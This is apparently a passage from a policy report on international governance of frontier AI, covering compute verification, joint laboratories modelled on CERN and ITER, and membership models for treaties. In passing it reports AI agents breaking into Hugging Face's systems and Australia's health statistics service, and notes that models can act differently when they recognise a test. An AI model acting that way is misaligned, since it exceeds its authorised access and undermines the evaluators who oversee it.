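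Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most also stress its limits. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

### Finding the chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* favours checking compute because frontier developers need it and chips are physical, countable and in few hands. According to Belfield, many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

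Several works in Hatz's review object that AI is software, which is harder to track than uranium. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of the data centre that trained it. That is a good reply for models still in training, but it does not help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which have no nuclear equivalent. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

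To estimate how many chips a country could hide, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but the paper still puts the number unaccounted for at around a million.

They also compared what data centres of different sizes look like from outside, measuring size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip:

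| Size | Power | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000 H100s** | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building |
| **1,000 H100s** | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| **100 H100s** | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing: it fits in a 12-metre container |

A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in a test sample and missed all four below that. These results apply to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

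Inspectors would have other sources of information, such as sales records, electricity bills and whistleblowers. They could also track new chips from the factory, and would then need to search only for chips sold before the agreement. Iraq shows why that search matters, because even a perfect count of declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones.

### Checking use without learning secrets

The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could tell the two uses apart partly by the traffic between chips, which have to exchange far more data during training. Slow cables would let a data centre run existing models but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also ask a developer to declare what its chips had done, then check the declaration by rerunning a randomly chosen part of the work and comparing the results.

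Rerunning part of a training run requires the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Drug companies helped defeat biological inspections that would have given inspectors less direct access. Managed access at chemical plants is a more hopeful precedent, because an inspector can confirm that a tank holds no nerve agent without learning how the plant makes its products. But it is harder to confirm what a training run is doing without seeing how it works.

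In confidential computing, two parties agree on a program, each supplies private inputs, and both learn only the result. A government might use this to test a rival's model without seeing the model's parameters or revealing the test questions to the developer. Recent chips can do this, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the protection would hold against every state. The board also suggests neutral data centres, which rival governments would build and guard together.

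One of the works in Hatz's review draws a different lesson from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It argues that governments should make permitted systems easy to tell apart from forbidden ones before negotiating limits. For AI, this could mean building separate data centres that can run models but not train them.

Inspecting only the training of new models would not cover dangerous uses of existing ones, such as designing better AI. The draft treaty discussed below concentrates on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies. Inspectors would now have to examine what models do as well as how developers train them, and nobody has shown that inspectors could do this reliably.

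### Acting before a run ends

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

This is about 2.9 million chip-days. The run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, 290 days on 10,000 chips and almost eight years on 1,000.

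The IAEA's one-month goal would be too slow for AI. A developer with 100,000 chips could start a forbidden run just after one inspection and finish it before the next. With 500,000 chips, the run would take less than six days. Inspectors would have to approve large runs in advance and monitor the biggest data centres continuously.

Better algorithms make the problem worse. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. If a model needs 10^26 operations today, a similar one would need 10^26 ÷ 3^t after t years:

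| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^26 | 29 days | 100,000 |
| **1** | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days | 33,000 |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 11,000 |
| **3** | 3.7 × 10^24 | 26 hours | 3,700 |
| **5** | 4.1 × 10^23 | 3 hours | 410 |

A treaty with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would stop covering this model within a year. Within three years, a developer could train it in a month at a site too small for satellites to identify reliably. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years' progress at the usual rate.

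Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have many more places to visit. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. An agency the size of the IAEA, which covers about 1,400 sites, might manage that. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Most of these do not train AI, but inspectors would have to find out which do.

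Judging by the figures, inspectors could probably keep up with very large training runs for a few years if governments agreed beforehand on a quick way to change the threshold. They would have much more trouble preventing a determined state from secretly reaching last year's level of ability. This conclusion is narrower than the one in some of the works Hatz reviewed, which conclude that AI moves too fast for an international institution.

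### Responding to a violation

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. After it reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, and the pressure helped bring about the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left that deal in 2018, even though inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. Accurate inspection reports can support an agreement, but they are not enough to preserve it when a major power wants to leave.

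The Security Council would be even less useful for AI, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions. Nuclear safeguards largely avoid this problem by leaving out the strongest states. The five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at selected civilian facilities. An AI agency that similarly exempted the strongest states would miss most frontier development.

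Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent. Under the 1987 missile treaty, each side could keep inspectors outside a former missile factory in the other's country for up to 13 years and check large vehicles as they left. Neither side needed the Security Council to enforce the treaty, because each could respond to a violation by building missiles of its own. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. In the game between countries A and B, such inspections would make the threat to hurry in later rounds more credible, because each country would find out sooner if the other cheated.

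Critics in Hatz's review also point out that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield replies that the leading states already see frontier AI as a security problem, and that tests of new models will produce better evidence. But another work in the review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. The United States and China would need a similar shared interest in restraint, and better test results might not create one.

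### Two blueprints

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. The agency could eventually inspect data centres itself, whereas the certification body in Trager and colleagues' proposal would judge only the national regulator.

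Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, and they want to stop development rather than supervise it. They presented their draft treaty at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The longer 2025 version of their paper contains the full text.

| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | The IASEAI draft treaty |
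|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Safe frontier development | No superintelligence until it is safe to build |
| **Counts** | Training runs of about 10^26 operations or more, and advanced chips | Training runs above 10^22 operations, and every cluster above 16 H100s |
| **Forbids** | Chip exports to states that do not comply | New training above 10^24 operations, and research that would advance AI towards superintelligence |
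| **Inspects** | Company reports first, then random chips in the largest data centres | All declared clusters continuously, and chip factories |
| **Leading members** | Probably the United States and its allies, without China | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| **Penalty** | Loss of access to chips | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

Belfield's plan could begin with little more than existing export controls. The agency would first compare companies' published promises with what they did, then try remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors into data centres. The IAEA is a good precedent for this gradual approach, since its early safeguards covered only small reactors. But a plan without China does not restrain the United States' main competitor, and withholding chips is no threat to the United States, which controls much of the supply.

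The IASEAI draft includes both powers and goes much further. Within 120 days, members would have to register every cluster above 16 H100s and move it to a declared site, unless it was already at one. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would first examine the code and data but could not take copies. The draft also addresses better algorithms directly by banning research that would sharply reduce the compute needed. Its technical director could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

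The strict limit of 10^24 operations is also harder to verify than Belfield's 10^26. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would reach it in 29 days, and a site of that size can look like an ordinary commercial building. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and national police to find such sites, but they concede that a government could sabotage its own search. Belfield's threshold, by contrast, would rise over time so that it covered only the largest models. This would keep inspections manageable, but increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold.

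The proposal acknowledges that neither the United States nor China would sign the draft today, and it recommends starting with confidence-building measures. The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. Inspectors could look for banned methods in the training code at declared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that this might catch some cheats, since someone with a small secret data centre would still want to use larger, monitored ones.

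### Which tools were ready in 2026

Governments could have started basic inspections in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres, chip factories and storage sites as usable now, although they take a lot of labour. The most demanding inspections, which would look for active deception and test some chips to destruction, were not yet practical. The main tools stood as follows:

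| Tool | Use | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **On-site inspection** | Count chips and examine equipment | Ready |
| **Satellite images** | Find large data centres | Ready, but weak against small or hidden sites |
| **Live video tours** | Check that chips are where the owner says | Fairly well established |
| **Confidential computing** | Test a model without revealing it | Available, but probably not safe against every state |
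| **Tamper-detecting power and network meters** | Distinguish training from other uses | In development |
| **Proof of training** | Confirm what a developer trained | Research |
| **Tamper-resistant checks inside chips** | Verify or block particular uses remotely | Research |

Experts disagreed widely about checks built into chips. Some told the UN Scientific Advisory Board that a system fit for use between states could reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. Even if the optimists are right, most of the world's chips would lack built-in checks for some years, so inspectors would still have to inspect them on site.

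American export controls could provide a trial of inspection methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on foreign buyers that could later support an AI treaty. In one, an auditor could order a buyer to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would be difficult if the buyer had resold them. This method is new, and it would be harder to use against a state than against a smuggler, because a government that breaks a treaty controls the police a smuggler has to hide from and can use them to keep inspectors out.

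## Joint laboratories and international ownership

Inspectors would check AI work that companies and national governments carry out. In a joint laboratory, several governments would pay for the work and control it together. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they disagree about what it would do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the ideas into five concepts. For frontier safety, three proposals matter most:

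- A safety laboratory would study how to make AI systems reliable and controllable, without trying to build the most capable models.
- A public developer would build frontier models under government control, in competition with private companies.
- A monopoly would be the only body in the world with permission to do the most dangerous development. Everyone else would have to stop.

A safety laboratory needs access to models that others own, a public developer needs money and chips, and an international monopoly needs the consent of every country that could build a rival. CERN is a precedent for sharing costs, but it has never needed companies' secrets or tried to stop others from conducting physics research.

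### How CERN works

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954, when the largest particle accelerators had become too expensive for any of them alone and many European physicists were leaving for the United States. By mid-2025 it had 25 member states. Its main rules are these:

- Each member has one vote on the governing council and sends two delegates, usually an official and a scientist. New members and major projects need unanimous approval.
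- Members pay in cash, in proportion to their average national income over the previous three years, up to a maximum share.
- CERN must make its results generally available, and its founding treaty rules out work for military purposes.

CERN's members have one vote each, so small contributors could outvote large ones. To prevent this, the finance committee's recommendations also need support from members that together pay 70% of the contributions. Contracts could also cause resentment. If a country has won less business than its contribution would justify, its companies may get a chance to match a lower bid from another country, provided their own bid was within 20% of it.

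In his chapter on CERN in Microsoft's collection of precedents, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran the laboratory from 1994 to 1998, credits its success to a flexible treaty and to governments' trust in its managers. Those governments have reviewed its management in depth only once, in the 1980s, when Britain was thinking of leaving. American officials, by contrast, reviewed the Superconducting Super Collider, a rival accelerator in Texas, almost continuously until Congress cancelled it in 1993.

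Cooperation at CERN was also easier because its discoveries had little immediate military or commercial value, which gave members little reason to hide them from each other. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

### ITER's delays

In 2006, China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. They expected it to cost about €5 billion and start operating in 2016. By 2024 the estimate had reached around €20 billion. ITER's managers then raised it by another €5 billion and moved the start of research to 2034.

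ITER's members contribute mostly parts instead of cash, so that their own industries gain experience. Llewellyn Smith notes that splitting large components between suppliers in different countries raised costs and caused technical problems. In 2022, engineers found that sections of the main vessel had edges too uneven to weld together reliably.

A joint AI laboratory could avoid some of this by buying standard chips with cash. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that data centres are modular, so governments could expand one much faster than they could expand a physics machine. But members with chip factories or cheap electricity would still want a share of the contracts. ITER has kept rival powers together through the war in Ukraine, but a delay as long as its 18 years would make an AI laboratory useless.

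### The plan for an atomic monopoly

The monopoly proposal is older than CERN. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the US State Department published a plan by a group of advisers. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. They thought that inspections alone would fail, because any country with its own uranium plants could secretly divert material to weapons. The Acheson–Lilienthal report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would work as follows:

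1. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines.
2. It alone would run the plants that made material suitable for bombs. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that it knew what a cheat might try.
3. Countries could carry out safer work, such as medical research, under licence.
4. The authority would spread its plants around the world. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs.

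This would have made cheating easier to recognise. Any national uranium enrichment plant would have been illegal, so inspectors would not have needed to judge what its owner planned to do with it.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Baruch Plan added punishments for violations, which Security Council members could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that governments first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then discuss controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach that December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan went no further.

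One of the works in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The terms gave it grounds for that view, since it would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons and expertise. Without a Soviet veto, a majority friendly to Washington could also have punished it. But fairer terms might have failed too, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years later.

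### Proposals and money for AI

In 2023, the researchers Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar monopoly for AI, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Its members would ban all other development of advanced AI. No government has adopted the idea.

Belfield, who also proposed the inspection agency and chip agreement, considers a joint American and Chinese laboratory neither feasible nor desirable because frontier AI has so much military value. He instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies. The proposal borrows from the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and receive technology and contracts according to how much they pay. The data centres would be in the United States, American agencies would protect them, and Washington would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners.

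The partnership would begin with a pilot project to train one frontier model. If that went well, the partnership would expand and eventually absorb other private and national projects, perhaps with a temporary exclusive right to buy the best chips. Belfield expected a data centre for the largest training runs of 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He also acknowledged that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overruns.

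European proposals are smaller. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a public developer that also does fundamental safety research. The developer's first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada. Public AI (2025) instead promotes an "Airbus for AI", a public-private frontier laboratory for countries outside the American and Chinese blocs.

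The European Commission has used the CERN name for its own projects. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, described a plan for large computing centres as "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025). The Commission has also planned RAISE, a virtual institute that would help scientists use AI. Two leaders of a European network of AI laboratories objected that neither resembles CERN, which has its own treaty, stable long-term funding and a single main site (Hoos and Irgens, *The European Commission is playing with words*). A Commission spokeswoman conceded that the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*.

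On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing so far to a joint laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that it will work on models of the physical world, training methods, simulation and tools for science; safety is not among these aims. The founders still have to set up its legal bodies and choose its leaders. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, operations should start in the second quarter of 2027.

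| | Purpose | Planned budget | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belfield's allied partnership** | Build frontier models | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Proposal |
| **Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI** | Build trustworthy frontier models | €30–35 billion over three years | Proposal |
| **EFAI** | Fundamental AI research | More than €1 billion | Companies have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help |
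| **RAISE** | AI for science | €107 million for a pilot | EU research funding for the pilot, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025) |

The computing centres are a much larger investment. Von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. They could supply a joint laboratory with computing power, but they are not one themselves. The nearest thing to a joint safety programme is the Alignment Project, a fund that gives grants to existing research teams. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's institute.

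### Does safety research need the biggest computers?

Much AI safety research does not require the latest or largest models. Chatham House notes that research into the internal workings of models may not require the latest ones. Researchers can also train small models to study how a behaviour develops. A laboratory with 1,000 H100 chips, which would cost tens of millions of dollars, could complete one training run a month at a hundredth the size of the largest run of 2025.

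But small models may not have the most worrying abilities. A weaker agent might never have gained access to Hugging Face's systems, for example, and a model can behave differently during a test only if it can recognise one. To study such problems, a safety laboratory would need the newest models, which belong to companies.

Chatham House suggests that an intergovernmental laboratory might be well placed to negotiate access to new models. It also warns that safety researchers who moved away from leading companies could learn less about them. Britain's institute lost its early access in September 2026 despite its large budget, so a joint laboratory would also need a legal right to study new models, ideally in the countries where developers train them.

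### Can a public developer catch up?

Supporters argue that a public developer could succeed without spending as much as American companies. The Centre for Future Generations points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with relatively modest resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends sharing the expensive first stage of training and then pursuing methods that depend less on scale. It also argues that there is a market for AI that hospitals and other demanding customers can rely on.

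The Centre for Future Generations proposes a budget of €10–12 billion a year, still far less than the roughly $170 billion in capital spending that Microsoft alone planned for 2026, according to Fortune. Not all of Microsoft's spending was for frontier AI.

EFAI's computing plans are smaller again. Its governments are considering 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, which is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. If they performed like H100s, the total would be:

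10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

A single training run as large as the largest of 2025 would use most of a year's allocation of computing time. It would also need thousands of processors in one place, and the founders have not said which sites will provide the time.

A separate European project does aim for the frontier. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model, after a competition that required more than 400 billion parameters (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). But Llama 3.1, which AI safety institutes tested in 2024, already had 405 billion. Size is a weak indicator of ability, and matching Llama's size two years later would not be enough to catch up with the frontier.

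Airbus is an encouraging precedent for government support, but European companies founded it in 1970 and it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. That pace could be too slow for a joint AI laboratory, because a frontier model can fall behind in months, whereas an airliner can sell for decades.

### Would members share dangerous results?

CERN's rule of open publication would be reckless for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Belfield suggests two safer ways to share such a model. Users in member countries could use it through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies under international monitoring. A central service is easier to protect, but the host country could switch it off.

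Earlier military partnerships suggest this risk is serious. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most sharing. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it. Allies in an AI partnership would want guaranteed access before they contributed, and the United States would be reluctant to promise it.

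### Less racing or more concentrated power?

If countries A and B developed frontier AI only through a shared laboratory, neither could gain a lead. In the game, each would lose 2 points by hurrying and gain nothing, so both would be careful. This works only if each believes the other has no secret project. As with uranium in 1946, a monopoly would simplify the inspectors' job, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, but the inspectors would still have to find it.

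An allied partnership without China would leave two competitors. Belfield argues that its members would have a clear lead and could therefore spend time on safety. One model in Hatz's review gives this some support, since closely matched rivals are especially dangerous in that model. By the same logic, a European public developer that caught up with American companies could make the race more dangerous, unless its governments held it to stricter safety rules and persuaded others to follow.

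In Belfield's judgement, an allied project ranks above private and national ones for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. Its advantage over a national project depends on whether allies can restrain the United States. If they are only consulted, their main leverage is the option to leave. CERN's 70% rule would not help much, because any member paying more than 30% could block a decision, and the United States would probably pay more than that.

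If chips could start a large training run only after every member had approved it, each member would have a real veto over training. The host country could still seize a finished model and use it alone. The advisers of 1946 proposed reducing the same danger with atomic plants by spreading them among many countries. An AI laboratory could similarly give every member a copy of its best model, but each additional copy would increase the risk of theft by spies.

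## Who should belong: all states, a coalition, or the leading powers

Belfield's joint laboratory would leave out China, whereas Scher and colleagues' inspection treaty would give China a veto. Governments that set up an AI institution have three basic ways to choose its members:

- Universal membership is open to every state, as at the UN.
- A coalition admits only states that meet some condition. They may share values, control part of the supply chain, or simply be willing to accept strict rules.
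- Leading-power membership covers only the states that could create the danger themselves. For frontier AI, these are mainly the United States and China.

### Breadth and depth

An agreement's breadth is the number of states that join it, and its depth is how much they have to change their behaviour. Governments often have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

In a hypothetical case, ten governments are negotiating how long developers must hold back a new model for outside testing. Two of them have 90% of the computing power, the same share that the United States and China together have of the largest known clusters. Each of these two would accept a one-week delay if the other did. Five more governments would accept eight weeks. The last three have no developers, want new technology quickly and would accept no delay.

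| Members | Longest delay they all accept | Share of computing power | Average delay across all development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten** | None | 100% | None |
| **Coalition of five** | 8 weeks | At most 10% | At most 0.8 weeks |
| **Two leading powers** | 1 week | 90% | 0.9 weeks |

The coalition has by far the strictest rule, but the leading powers achieve slightly more with a weak one. The coalition would overtake them if its rule also influenced developers abroad. If developers in the two leading countries applied the eight weeks to a tenth of their work to keep selling to the coalition, the average would rise to about 1.5 weeks.

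George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a few committed states should start and admit others later, so that reluctant states cannot weaken the rules at the outset. Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off between broad membership and strong rules arises when every member has to adopt the same policy. If members can make different promises, a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' commitments. The three governments without developers could, for example, promise only to share incident reports.

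### The case for a UN institution

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the UN in New York. The text, in the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

- Companies should test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
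- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal at its launch, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. No permanent member of the UN Security Council was on the launch list, though other leaders can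 still add their names.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories want stronger oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This concern for access gives poorer states a reason to take part that a purely restrictive agreement would not. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the idea of an institution the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

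A November 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, makes a fuller case for the UN. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report, and most of the contributors were Chinese. It argues that the UN's near-universal membership gives it a legitimacy no smaller group can match. It criticises "small cliques" for setting access standards and rules for everyone else, and export controls for deepening distrust. The report proposes a platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that would first coordinate existing UN bodies and could later take on binding conventions and oversight.

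The report also recommends that existing UN talks on AI handle risks at different levels. Technical experts would discuss routine risks, specialised organisations would deal with those in their own sectors, and national representatives, joined by senior leaders if necessary, would meet about the most serious. However, nearly 200 governments could still fail to agree, and the report does not explain how its proposed platform would overrule a major power.

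The September appeal leaves even more undecided. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires no testing. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that he told the news agency AWP the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing existing laws and holding developers liable.

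Spielkamp is probably right about the time a treaty would take. The EU can also act sooner, because it has been able to fine developers since August. But Moldova and Kenya have neither frontier developers nor large markets, so better enforcement in Brussels and Washington would protect them only if it happened to cover harm abroad. A universal institution would at least give them a way to ask for that protection.

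### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has sponsored the World AI Cooperation Organization, which any state can join. Its 29 founders included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Kenya, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and four Central Asian states. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. By November, 38 countries had signed.

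Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, identifies four aims in the founding agreement: to make human-centred AI available to all, cooperate in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access, and address AI's risks together. The organisation covers only civilian AI. One of its functions is to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it.

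A Council of all members makes decisions, supported by a Secretariat. At least two-thirds of members must attend, and they try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 could carry a decision if all 26 voted. China has no veto, though it hosts the headquarters in Shanghai and is by far the strongest AI power in the group. Members will pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves.

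The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Beijing Daily (2026) reported that China's legislature approved it on 6 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month, but its foreign ministry still had to notify China, according to Vesti (2026), a Russian state news service. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) reported that the agreement would take effect on 26 November. However, it gave the same date for the Russian decree and named no third country that had ratified, so it may have confused the two dates.

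Supporters of the organisation say it meets a need that the safety institutions have neglected. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua reported. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. A government whose officials cannot assess an AI model may find that help more useful than a declaration about AI risks.

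The organisation has so far planned little safety work. In July Xinhua listed its three priorities as capacity-building, practical cooperation in technology and industry, and support for the UN. None involves testing frontier models, reporting incidents or inspecting data centres. The same report said that membership would not bring governments unnecessary restrictions on their AI development. Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually produce binding rules, but its members would first have to want them.

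### Why the United States refuses global regulation

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would keep people from benefiting from AI, and that officials could use fears about risk to justify such control. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

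The American position rests on reasonable concerns. If each country had one vote, governments with no frontier developer could impose burdens on American companies and bear none themselves. Some of those governments censor their citizens and might use global rules on AI content to justify the censorship. A universal body could also be slow to correct a bad rule, and the United States would bear most of the burden.

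However, these arguments apply to a powerful regulator, not to every universal body. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, even though the panel cannot tell any government what to do. Refusing global regulation also does not let each country choose its own level of risk. For example, an American company's AI agent broke into Australia's health statistics service.

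The United States does cooperate when it can choose its partners. It belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and has agreed with China to set up an incident channel. It also leads Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI and supply chains. By October 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories, of which only Kazakhstan had also joined the Shanghai organisation, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* by RUSI, a London think tank. RUSI explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Other countries in that position may also resist being forced to choose.

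### An agreement between two powers

Some supporters of limits on AI would start with the United States and China alone. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that these were the only two AI superpowers and so had a brief opportunity to prevent the most dangerous developments before other countries caught up. Two governments can also negotiate secretly and share information that they would not give to 190 others.

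An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development, but it might not address the risks other countries face. The two governments could agree to protect their own nuclear command systems from AI agents and do nothing to protect hospitals in Kenya. They could also agree to keep advanced AI from other countries and present this as a safety measure. Other states could reduce that danger by asking for a limited right, such as prompt warning of incidents that affect them, rather than a vote on the whole agreement.

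### How the ozone treaty gained members

The Montreal Protocol started without many of the countries it needed, including China and India. To enter into force, it needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The consumption requirement prevented the treaty from starting with only countries that had little to give up. An AI treaty with a similar rule for computing power could not start without the United States, which has about three-quarters of the known total. The Shanghai agreement has no such requirement, so three countries with no frontier developer could have brought it into force.

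The protocol's members then restricted trade with countries outside it:

1. From 1990, members could not import the chemicals from non-members.
2. From 1993, they could not export the chemicals to non-members.
3. In the same year, most members also stopped importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.
4. They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not easily identify the goods.

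A non-member could escape the restrictions by proving that it already met the treaty's limits, which made the measures easier to defend as environmental protection. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the trade restrictions were central to the treaty's success. As more countries joined, those outside lost more of their trade and had a stronger reason to join.

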